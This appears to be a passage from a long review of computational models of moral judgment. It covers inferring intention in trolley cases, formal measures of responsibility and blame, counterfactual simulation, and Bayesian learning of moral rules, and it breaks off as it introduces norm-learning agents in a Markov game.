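To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 versions of the switch case. In every version, an agent named Hank threw the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to spare those on the main track. They also used a slider to estimate whether Hank thought that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

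The observer in the model doesn't know what Hank wants, so the program generates many possible versions of him, discards those who would not have thrown the switch, and counts how many of the rest intended harm. Before this filtering, 10% of the versions want to kill as many people as possible, and the others have a 5% chance of wanting to kill the people on any given track. A little over half believe in putting loved ones first and value a brother as much as 30 strangers.

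The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers. A version with three of its five listed parameters reached 0.95. (Neither count includes the four numbers that set the shape of the two logistic functions.)

The clearest evidence for the intention term comes from two cases in which Hank throws a switch that kills two strangers. Participants mostly judge this impermissible when he does it to save one stranger, but they judge it permissible when he does it to save his brother. Without the intention term, the model's predictions depend only on the number of lives, so it predicts 43% approval for both. The full model predicts different judgments because love for his brother is an innocent reason to throw the switch, like the driver's hurry. When Hank has no such reason, malice is a more plausible explanation. The paper plots the reduced model's predictions but reports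 no correlation to show how much worse it fits overall.

This result supports the idea that people infer motives and use them to judge permissibility, but it provides little evidence about the counterfactual test. All 11 cases use the layout of the switch case, in which nobody's body stops the trolley, so Hank intends a death only if he wants it for its own sake. A simpler model that estimated how malicious he was, without distinguishing means from side effects, might have fitted equally well.

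### Good deeds, bad motives and indifference

The 2015 equations can predict too much approval for people who are indifferent to others. Suppose the owner of a train company throws a switch to protect his valuable equipment on the main track, which saves one person but kills five. He doesn't want anyone to die, so p is close to 0, and the equations predict about 76% approval.

Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, replaced the weighted average with a rule that also requires an intention to help. For actions that cause harm, his formula simplifies to

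permissibility = P(help) × (1 − P(harm)) × 1 / (1 + gap)

P(help) and P(harm) are the probabilities that the agent intended to help and to harm someone. The gap is how far the result falls short of the best available result. The owner's P(help) is close to 0, so the predicted approval is also close to 0.

Three new studies, with 202, 198 and 245 participants, covered 58 cases. One repeated the brother cases and added versions in which Hank does nothing. In these cases, people always found doing nothing more acceptable than throwing the switch. Another study used the layout with two switches and varied the probability that the second one was broken. People judged the plan less permissible as the expected number of deaths rose. When the second switch was certain to work, Hank could have saved everyone, and people strongly condemned him for doing nothing.

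The remaining study put equipment worth over $20 million on one of the tracks. When the owner sacrificed more people to save fewer people and the equipment, participants inferred that he wanted to save the equipment and did not want to kill anyone. When he saved the larger group along with the equipment, they mostly assumed that he had acted to save the people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act can be permissible even if done for a bad reason, such as rescuing someone only to become famous. The study barely tests this claim, because participants rarely attributed a bad reason to someone who had an obvious good one.

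Across all three studies, the correlation was 0.95, with four free parameters. Kleiman-Weiner also tested a rival model that predicts each answer directly from features such as the number of people on each track, without inferring anyone's intentions. When he fitted both models to half of the data and tested them on the other half, the correlation was 0.94 for his model and 0.71 for the rival. This comparison somewhat favors his model. The rival's 96 parameters were fitted to only 144 data points, half of the 288 average answers, so overfitting probably explains part of the gap. Many of the answers also concern intentions and values, which his model was built to connect. None of the cases involves harming someone as a means.

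The new formula makes the loop problem worse. When an observer is certain that the agent intended harm, P(harm) is 1 and the formula predicts zero approval, however many lives the act saves. The plan in the loop case makes the intent to harm certain, so uncertainty about intentions cannot explain why so many people approved of it.

### The closeness problem

As in the loop case, the counterfactual test classifies the death of the man on the footbridge as a side effect, because the plan requires only his body. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the death follows so closely on the intended collision that it seems absurd to call it unintended. A clearer case is a surgeon who cuts out a healthy man's heart to save a patient. The surgeon needs the heart and would be happy for the man to survive without it, but few people would accept that as a defence against a charge of intentional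 killing.

The verdict on the footbridge case depends on what the modeller counts as harm. The table treats the collision as harm. If only death counted, p would drop to 0.1 and the 2015 equations would predict 80% approval, the same as for the switch case. Mikhail avoids this problem by including a prohibition on battery as well as homicide. This works for trolley cases, though a sceptic could still argue that the plan requires only the man's weight, not his injuries.

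In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention more generally, using causal models instead of influence diagrams. A causal model is a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on others. They show that in the loop case, whether the agent intends the man's death depends on the choice of variables. The agent intends only the collision if the collision and the death are separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. They think the single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

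That is a reasonable description of why the surgeon's defence fails. It also means the definition cannot settle a disputed case by itself, because people who disagree about whether the agent intended a death can each choose variables that support their view. An experimenter could test the idea by varying how survivable the collision seems. If Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are right, people should be less likely to say the agent intended the death when survival is easy to imagine.

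### Outcomes that are welcome but not needed

A person may also be glad of an outcome that the plan doesn't require. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he wants only Rufus dead, he would plant it even if it could not affect Sibella, so her death is a side effect. But suppose he wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would then plant it even if it could affect only one of them. A test that considers each death separately would therefore count neither as intended, which is plainly wrong.

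Their definition solves this by testing sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect a set of outcomes if two conditions hold:

1. If those outcomes were going to turn out as the action would make them, whatever the agent did, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent.
2. No smaller set has this property.

Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway. He would still have a reason if only one of them were, so he intends both deaths. The 2015 test, which also involves finding a smallest set, gives the same answer.

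The definition gives less convincing results when an agent has both a good reason and a malicious one. For example, a man throws the switch to save five people, but he also hates the person on the side track. The five people's survival is worth 5 to him, the death 1, and the effort of throwing the switch −0.05. If the five were going to survive anyway, he would still throw it for the sake of the death. If the death were going to happen anyway, he would still throw it to save the five. So he intends both. Now suppose that the switch is dangerous to reach, so that throwing it is worth −2 to him. If the five were safe, he would no longer throw it, so the definition now classes the death as a side effect, even though only the effort has changed. With the easy switch, the 2015 equations also predict only 16% approval for the rescue, which he would have carried out even without the hatred.

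The definition can also miss outcomes that an agent is plainly aiming at. For example, a student who values good grades and a job at 10 each studies for an exam to get the grades and, through them, the job. Guaranteeing the grades would also guarantee the job, so the grades alone form the smallest set, and by the definition she doesn't intend to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. This produces the right answer, but a modeller who didn't already know that answer would have no basis in the definition for adding the variable.

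### Which alternatives count

The 2015 test depends on whether the agent would have made a different choice from all the available options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare the action with a reference set of alternatives that the modeller chooses. For example, a man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5 to him, and saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George.

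If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to protect his shoes. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes too, because had they been safe in any case, saving the pair would have been worth 19 and he would have done that instead. Most observers would surely agree that he intends to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the rescue of Tom and Jim in the set because society regards it as the moral choice. On their account, an observer may therefore need to judge what a person ought to have done before inferring what that person intended, whereas in the permissibility models the inference runs only from intention to verdict.

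## Assigning blame by simulating what would have happened otherwise

How much people blame someone depends on the difference the person made as well as on what the person intended. Modellers distinguish cause, responsibility and blame, which people mix together in everyday speech. A cause is anything that contributed to the outcome, and an act either is a cause or isn't. Causal responsibility is the degree to which the act contributed. Blame also depends on foresight and intention. If a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient through an unforeseeable side effect, she causes the death and may be fully causally responsible for it, but few people would blame her.

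### Counting how many things would have to change

The usual test of cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is counterfactual. An act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when several acts are each enough to produce the outcome. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. Each of his three wounds would have killed him alone. He would still have died if any single marksman had not fired, so by the but-for test none of them caused his death.

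Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a more generous definition, on which an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some suitable alternative situation. They then measure responsibility by how far that situation is from what really happened:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the person's act. For each marksman N is 2, because the other two would have had to hold their fire, so his responsibility is 1/3. The barrister's decision to aim has a responsibility of 1, because nobody would have fired without it.

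Votes show the same pattern. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. These six values add up to 6 because responsibility in this sense is not a fixed amount divided among people. Lagnado and colleagues point out that the law often works similarly, in that a murderer does not get a shorter sentence merely for having accomplices.

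How much responsibility each person gets depends on how the modeller describes the case. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hits, Billy's responsibility falls to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1, because the modeller can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit and ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. But Billy never misses, so this requires imagining that he throws and misses for no reason. Ruling out such unreasonable situations returns Suzy's responsibility to 1/2.

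Chockler and Halpern calculate blame by averaging a person's responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible before acting. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use beliefs that the person did not actually hold. A doctor who never considered that a drug might be dangerous gets no blame based on her actual beliefs, but a great deal based on the beliefs she would have had if she had read the warnings. The measure leaves out intentions, so it covers only some of what people mean by blame.

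### Pivotality and criticality in team games

Psychologists have tested the measure mainly with team games, where they can control how individual results combine. An act is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. In the triangle game, which Lagnado and colleagues review, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure, and participants rated each player's responsibility for the win or loss. In one version, a team won if at least one player got the right answer. The more players who were right, the less credit each received, as the formula predicts. But participants blamed players more for larger errors, even when the size could not have affected the result.

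The pattern of credit also fits a simpler theory, in which people divide a fixed amount among everyone who succeeded. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this theory with teams whose players had unequal roles. In one game, a team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. If everyone fails except C, only D would have to change for A to become pivotal, so A's responsibility is 1/2. If everyone fails except B, three players would have to change, so A's responsibility is 1/4. Dividing a fixed amount of blame among those who failed would give A the same share in both cases, because three players fail in each. But participants blamed A more when only C had succeeded.

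The same game revealed a weakness in the formula. When all four players failed, N was 2 for each of them, yet participants blamed C and D more than A and B. The team needed both C and D to succeed, but only one of A and B.

Omissions raise a related difficulty. If several bystanders watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, each is pivotal and gets a responsibility of 1, however many there are. This conflicts with the bystander effect, in which people feel less responsible when others could also help. Lagnado and colleagues therefore added criticality, which is how important a person's contribution seems before anyone has acted. It is 1 if the group cannot succeed without that person, and 1/n if any one of n people would be enough. A lone bystander has a criticality of 1, and one of twenty has 0.05.

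In a test of the combination, 40 people online judged contestants in a game show where each player had to click a moving dot often enough in a limited time. With criticality held constant, a player's average responsibility on a 100-point scale was 48 when N was 2, 58 when N was 1, and 82 when the player was pivotal. With N fixed at 1, it was 25 for a less critical player and 66 for a more critical one. Overall, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the 1/(N + 1) formula alone, 0.67 with criticality alone, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two.

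This is good evidence that both factors matter, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A version that classed players only as pivotal or not reached 0.89 when combined with criticality, because the two measures of pivotality gave nearly the same predictions for these games. The formula also got some cases backwards. When all four players failed, it gave each a responsibility of 1/4 if the task required all of them to succeed and 1 if it required only one, but participants assigned more responsibility in the task that required everyone.

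The formula also leaves out timing, which affects blame and credit. In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) had players contribute one after another and found that the last player got less blame or credit if the result was already certain before their turn.

### Replacing the count with a simulation

Counting changes works for votes and for players who either pass or fail. It is much less natural for a car crash, where a slightly different speed or angle might have changed the outcome. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and his co-workers replace the count with a probability. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews their counterfactual simulation model, which requires a mental model of how the world works, a way to change something in it, and the ability to simulate the consequences.

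Suppose ball A knocks into ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, the model removes A and runs the scene again many times, adding a little random noise each time because nobody can predict B's path perfectly. If B misses the gate in 80 of 100 runs, the model's causal judgment is 0.8. In experiments with animated collisions, participants gave higher causal ratings the more certain they were that the outcome would have been different without the first ball. The model also covers omissions and events with several causes. Omissions are harder to simulate because the observer has to decide what the missing act would have been and add it to the scene.

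*Causal Judgment in the Wild* extends the approach beyond physics by applying a similar counterfactual model to the 2020 US presidential election. Using only election forecasts and the list of states Joe Biden had won, the model predicted people's views about which states had caused his victory. Forecasts are not designed to explain events, so this result suggests that people use the same knowledge to predict events and to explain them.

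### What an act reveals about the person

Unlike a ball, a person has skill and character, so their actions can change what others expect from them. Most theories predict that people get more credit for a success when their action was unexpected. But other researchers had found that participants gave more credit for the expected action, choosing the option with the best odds. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) explain both results in *Lucky or clever?* by asking what the action suggests about the person's future performance.

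Consider a goalkeeper who knows that a striker shoots left 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. An average goalkeeper goes by these odds, a skilled one can usually tell where this particular shot is going, and an unskilled one misreads the signs and tends to dive the wrong way. Suppose that 60% of goalkeepers are average, 20% skilled and 20% unskilled. Each chooses by a softmax rule with β set to 5. If the shot goes left, a skilled goalkeeper dives left 99% of the time, an average one 5% and an unskilled one 1%. By Bayes' rule, a goalkeeper who saves this shot is skilled with a probability of

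(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.86

If the goalkeeper saves a shot to the right, the probability that the goalkeeper is skilled is only about 0.26, because an average goalkeeper would usually have saved it too. The unexpected save therefore earns more credit. Someone who correctly bets on a spinner's unlikely colour gets little credit, because few people believe anyone can be skilled at predicting spinners, and the bet looks like bad judgment that happened to win.

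The model compares the performance an observer expects from a person before and after seeing that person act. If the expectation rises, the person gets credit for a good outcome, and if it falls, the person gets blame for a bad one. A separate term reflects whether the act was pivotal. Gerstenberg and colleagues report that the model closely matched people's judgments in three experiments, which included judgments of goalkeepers, game-show contestants and gardeners. These cases all concern achievement, so the results may not extend to moral failings such as negligent driving.

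### Joining simulation to intention

Judgments of helping and harming also depend on intention. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg give the example of a small child who tries to help with the shopping but slows everyone down. Inverse planning can establish that the child meant to help, but showing that the child didn't actually help requires comparing the trip with the one the parent would have made alone.

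The experiments used animations of two figures on a grid. Red has to reach a star before time runs out. Blue can move boxes out of Red's way or into it. The model infers Blue's intention from its moves, then removes Blue and simulates how often the outcome would have changed. It predicts responsibility from a weighted sum of the inferred intention and this frequency.

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 animations. Four groups of 50 rated, respectively, Blue's intention, Red's chances without Blue, Blue's effort, and Blue's responsibility. The second experiment, with 150 people and 24 animations, used more sophisticated figures. Red tried to guess Blue's intention, and Blue could pretend to help. The table shows how well different predictors correlated with average responsibility ratings.

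| Predictors | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | not tested |
| Visible features, such as the number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The predictors for intention, effort and the counterfactual were other participants' average ratings, not the program's output. The correlations therefore show how people combine these judgments, and separate comparisons show how well the program reproduces them. In the first experiment, the program's output correlated with participants' ratings at 0.93 for intention and 0.97 for the counterfactual.

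The combined model fits best in both experiments, but it may not describe most individuals. It was the best model for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but for only 14 of 50 in the second. Intention alone or the counterfactual alone better predicted the ratings of the other 36. Wu and colleagues suggest that the harder animations left people unsure and led them to rely on different cues. If so, the average for the second experiment partly mixes people who judged by intention with people who judged by the counterfactual.

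A third experiment, with 100 people, asked about Red's responsibility for its own failure. Half of the participants first saw an earlier round in which Blue had helped or hindered Red, and they rated Red's responsibility at 73 out of 100. The other half saw only the later round and rated it at 44. The useful counterfactual here concerns Red's beliefs, and is whether Red would have succeeded if it had learned from the first round. Predictions based on this counterfactual correlated with the ratings at 0.79. The result may help explain why people blame victims for failing to anticipate harm, even when the offender's intentions are clear.

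Effort, rather than intention, might explain some judgments of blame, since people tend to judge someone more harshly for working hard to bring about a bad outcome. Xiang and colleagues (2023) found that, in joint tasks, judgments of responsibility depended both on how much effort people made and on whether a different effort would have changed the result. In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, however, effort was a poor substitute for intention, because Blue could work equally hard to clear Red's path or to block it.

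### The degree of blameworthiness

The 2018 paper by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that defines intention also defines a degree of blameworthiness, from 0 to 1. It compares what the person did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (K − extra cost) / K

Here δ is how much the act raised the probability of the harm compared with the alternative, or zero if it did not raise it. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person, also with a minimum of zero. K is larger than any of the costs, and a larger K makes costs count less as an excuse. The person's blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

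Suppose an agent can pull a lever or leave it alone. If the agent leaves it, six people die. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, and the sixth dies with a probability of 0.2. Ignoring any downsides of pulling the lever, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five. An agent is blameworthy for a harm only if another option would have made that harm less likely.

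The cost term matters most for omissions. Suppose Bob lets Tom die when he could have saved him only by giving up his own life. Then δ is 1, the same as if Bob had killed him. If Bob's life counts as a cost of 100 and K is 101, his blameworthiness is 1/101, or about 0.01. If he had only needed to throw a rope, at a cost of 1, it would have been 0.99. These values are sensible, but they depend on K, which the modeller chooses. If K is 1,000, Bob's blameworthiness for not giving up his life is 0.9. The definition also makes failing to prevent a harm, when preventing it would have cost nothing, as blameworthy as a harmful act, whereas participants in Hauser and colleagues' experiments judged harmful acts to be worse.

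Because the definition uses probabilities from before the act, it can account for the bystander effect. Suppose five other people could help, and each independently has a 0.3 probability of doing so. The chance that none will is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so a bystander who does nothing raises the probability of harm by only about 0.17, compared with 1 for somebody who is alone. As with Chockler and Halpern's measure, these probabilities need not be the ones the person believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would still blame a drunk driver who thought an accident was unlikely.

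### Overdetermined harm and replaceable people

The feature that helps with bystanders causes a problem when everyone takes part in the harm. Suppose ten fishermen share a fishing ground, and the stock will collapse if three or more overfish. All ten do. If each was justifiably certain that the others would overfish, his own restraint would have changed nothing, so his blameworthiness is zero and nobody is to blame for an avoidable harm. The 1/(N + 1) formula at least gives each man 1/8, since seven others would have had to hold back before his choice mattered.

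Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this kind of result disconcerting. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1 because together they could have saved the stock, and then using Chockler and Halpern's measure to distribute the blame. They leave open how this should work. Some evidence suggests that people think about joint causes as a unit. In two experiments, *Plural Causes* found that judgments about whether A and B together caused something were not simple combinations of the judgments about A and about B.

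A single person can also be unnecessary because someone else was ready to step in. Suppose a guard follows orders to lock a gate and traps a crowd. Removing him from the simulation leaves the gate open, so he seems to have made the difference. But if he had refused, his commander would have sent another guard. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, propose a model that simulates replacing the person instead of removing them. If nine out of ten possible replacements would have locked the gate, the outcome changes in only a tenth of the simulations, and the model predicts little responsibility. This describes why people find the excuse that anyone would have done the same persuasive, but does not show that the excuse is a good one. An observer who cares about the guard's intentions may still blame him heavily.

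Some results fit none of these counterfactual measures very well. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports judgments about two people, A and B, whose actions led to a death. Participants put the chance that the victim would have died anyway at 15% without A and 23% without B, so they considered A slightly more necessary, but they tended to rate B as more of a cause and more to blame. Participants who thought the death would have happened without A blamed him less, as the models predict, but the study found no such relationship for B.

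### Does the wish to blame come first?

In all of these models, the observer works out who caused what, considers beliefs and intentions, and then assigns blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people often start with the desire to blame. In his culpable control model, they spontaneously dislike or disapprove of someone, want to blame them, and then exaggerate their causal role to justify the blame. In his best-known experiment, participants read about a young man who speeds home and crashes into another car. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Participants saw him as more of a cause of the accident when he had cocaine to hide, even though the driving was the same.

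Modellers can reply that causal judgments are sensitive to norms even when nobody wants to blame anyone. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of cause that takes into account what is normal or typical. Wu and colleagues note that people find it easier to imagine alternatives to abnormal events than to normal ones. Hiding cocaine is abnormal, so people readily think that the driver would not have been speeding without the drugs. He would not have been speeding without the present either, but a present is so ordinary that few people imagine the situation without it.

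This reply explains Alicke's result without appealing to bias, but it also makes the models harder to refute, because a modeller can attribute almost any odd causal judgment to the choice of counterfactual. The two views are also partly compatible. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people in a dispute are good at choosing the causal models and counterfactuals that favour their own side, which is close to Alicke's claim.

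The ratings of Red's chances without Blue give a more direct test. If disliking Blue distorted people's views of what it had caused, they should have exaggerated how well Red would have done without a Blue that was trying to hinder it. The simulation of Red alone does not include Blue's motives, yet its predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.97, which suggests there was little such distortion. However, Alicke's theory concerns people who arouse real disapproval, and Blue is only a figure on a grid that keeps another figure from getting a star. A fair test would need the same separate counterfactual ratings for a case like the cocaine one.

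## Learning a moral rule from a few examples

A child who learns not to break other children's toys rarely concludes that she must also stop everyone else from breaking them. Many moral rules likewise forbid causing a harm but not letting it happen. Parents seldom explain the difference, and defenders of moral grammar treat such untaught distinctions as evidence of innate knowledge (the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument). The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his co-workers think children can work out the difference from what they hear, because if the rule also covered letting toys get broken, some adult would probably have complained about that too.

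Nichols calls a rule act-based if it prohibits producing an outcome but still permits allowing it. A consequence-based rule prohibits both. Every violation of the act-based rule also violates the consequence-based one, so examples of people doing harm can't rule out the broader rule, however many a learner sees. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that learners should still favour the narrower rule, because of a principle that psychologists also use to explain how people learn words.

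### The size principle

According to the size principle, examples favour the narrowest hypothesis that covers them all, and they favour it more strongly with each new example. This follows from Bayes' rule if the learner assumes that the examples are random draws from everything the true rule covers. Each kind of violation then has a probability of 1/size, where size is the number of kinds the rule covers. For n independent examples, the likelihood is

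P(examples | rule) = (1 / size)ⁿ

If the rule fails to cover even one of the examples, the likelihood is 0.

Suppose the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of act that break toys, such as throwing them and treading on them. The broad rule covers those 4 plus 8 ways of letting toys get broken, for a total of 12. A child hears adults object to three violations, all of them acts. The likelihood is (1/4)³ = 1/64 for the narrow rule and (1/12)³ = 1/1,728 for the broad one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1, up from 3 to 1 after one example and 9 to 1 after two. If the child started with no preference between the rules, the narrow rule now has a probability of 96%. If an adult then scolds the child even once for standing by while the dog chews a doll, the likelihood of the narrow rule drops to 0.

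Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, borrow an illustration from the 2016 article. Someone rolls a die and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. If the die had ten sides, it would be a suspicious coincidence that no roll was above 4. By the formula, the rolls favour a four-sided die over a ten-sided one by (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500 to 1.

Nichols develops the idea in a 2021 book, *Rational rules*. May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* how the book extends it to the distinction between intended harm and side effects. A pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm and make the classmate cry as a side effect. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended ones should infer a rule against those alone. This is a rival explanation of a pattern that Mikhail attributes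 to an innate doctrine of double effect. It explains only part of the doctrine, because a rule that covers intended harm and ignores side effects does not require the good to outweigh the bad.

### Learning what kind of rule to expect

In the 2016 experiments, participants saw sample violations of an invented rule and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the article, reports that when the samples showed someone doing something that caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent an outcome.

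In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred an act-based rule from a single sample violation. The size principle alone does not easily explain this, because one example multiplies the odds only by the ratio of the two rules' sizes. Participants seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence, which could be an innate bias.

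Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn to expect rules to be act-based. Most of the rules that people come across are act-based, so they form an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like, and apply it to each new rule. For example, suppose a child starts with no idea what share of rules is act-based and then learns ten rules, nine of them act-based. A standard formula puts the probability that the next rule is act-based at (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), which is odds of 5 to 1. One sample violation from the toy example multiplies these odds by 3, giving 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A child without the overhypothesis would reach only 75%. A model that learns about single rules and about rules in general at the same time is called a hierarchical Bayesian model. Researchers also use this type of model for learning how much other people's welfare counts.

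The explanation depends on what children hear. May reports that ordinary experience and a collection of recorded conversations support Nichols, because adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But he also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The model can easily learn rules against these, since one clear example of a wrongful omission rules out the narrow version. If such rules are common in childhood, however, the overhypothesis should be weaker than Ayars and Nichols need it to be.

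Nichols also has to explain why children don't simply learn moral rules from reward and punishment, as a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of its cage. He answers that parents can state the rule, and that only a sadistic parent would rely on punishment instead. May thinks children need both, because parents say "don't lie" without mentioning the exceptions. Children learn about white lies by noticing that nobody gets punished for them and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

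### When no rule mentions the act

People who know a set of rules will eventually face an act that none of the rules mentions. In Mikhail's model, anything the rules do not forbid is permissible, and this default is part of the innate grammar. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, tested whether people could learn this default or its opposite from how someone teaches them.

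In a series of studies, some participants learned prohibitions and others learned permissions. They were then asked about acts that the lessons had not covered. Participants who had learned prohibitions tended to assume that these acts were allowed. Those who had learned permissions tended to assume that they were forbidden, but less reliably, and in the first two studies, with 114 and 49 people, their answers did not differ significantly from chance. A later study with 93 people added a group that learned both kinds of rule. The three groups gave significantly different answers, and the mixed group leaned somewhat towards treating unmentioned acts as allowed.

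Gaus and Nichols explain this by pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a teacher picks examples to be helpful. Suppose a learner thinks a barn is equally likely to be off limits or open, and expects a teacher who is listing prohibitions to mention a ban on the barn 80% of the time if there is one. If the teacher doesn't mention the barn, the probability that it is off limits falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 17%. If the teacher is instead listing permissions, and would mention an open barn 80% of the time, not mentioning it raises the probability that it is off limits to about 83%. Some participants reasoned similarly. One wrote that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that."

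So the default that Mikhail builds into the grammar can change with a short lesson. The lean towards liberty after mixed training could be an innate preference, but adults who have spent decades hearing prohibitions would show it too. (Gaus and Nichols also argue that a society does better if it permits whatever it has not forbidden, because people can then respond to new circumstances without first justifying themselves. That is a claim about which default to adopt, and the experiments do not bear on it.)

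### Rules that bind only one group

Rules can also cover only some people. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists attribute such parochial rules to a tribal bias, an automatic tendency to see a group's habits as rules for that group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) argue in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that people could infer such rules by the size principle, and report an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

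Researchers introduced 480 adults online to an island of about 100 cartoon creatures called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking it. The researchers varied the size of the offenders' group. If the rule applied to everyone and ribbon-wearers were spread evenly over the island, it would be a striking coincidence for all four offenders to come from a 20% minority, but not for all four to come from an 80% majority. A tribal bias gives no reason for group size to matter, because both groups behave identically.

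Group size mattered, as the table shows. The predictions come from a model that starts with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone. In the 100% condition, only one group lived on the island. The last column shows how strongly, by Bayes' rule, a learner would have to favour a rule for everyone beforehand to give the observed answers.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Predicted to apply the rule to the other group | Observed | Prior odds needed |
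|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | about 2 to 1 |

Partington and colleagues conclude that people make the right kind of statistical inference but start with a bias towards inclusive rules, the opposite of tribalism. The last column poses a problem for this conclusion, because no single bias fits all four conditions. Participants responded to group size far less than they should under the formula. Perhaps some firmly expected a rule for everyone while others had no preference. Or perhaps many doubted that the four offenders were a random draw, in which case group size would be weak evidence about the rule.

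A second experiment, over video calls, tested 120 children with groups of 20% and 80%. Like the adults, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule only to the offenders' group more often when that group was the minority (33% of usable trials) than when it was the majority (18%). Five- and six-year-olds showed no such pattern (8% and 15%) and mostly applied the rule to everyone. When asked to put the rule into words, though, children were more likely to state a parochial one in the minority condition, and the researchers report that this held for the younger children too.

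People therefore seem to expect new rules to be narrow about omissions but broad about who must follow them. The size principle favours narrower rules in both cases, so the difference must come from prior expectations. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may have learned the inclusive bias as an overhypothesis, from earlier rules that applied to everyone.

### Agents that learn norms by watching

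In these experiments, someone points at a violation and labels it. Newcomers to a society often get much less help and have to notice what people avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built artificial agents that learn this way. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in steps, and each new situation depends on the previous one and on what everyone did. Here the agents gather apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so the agents do better if some of them clean the river.

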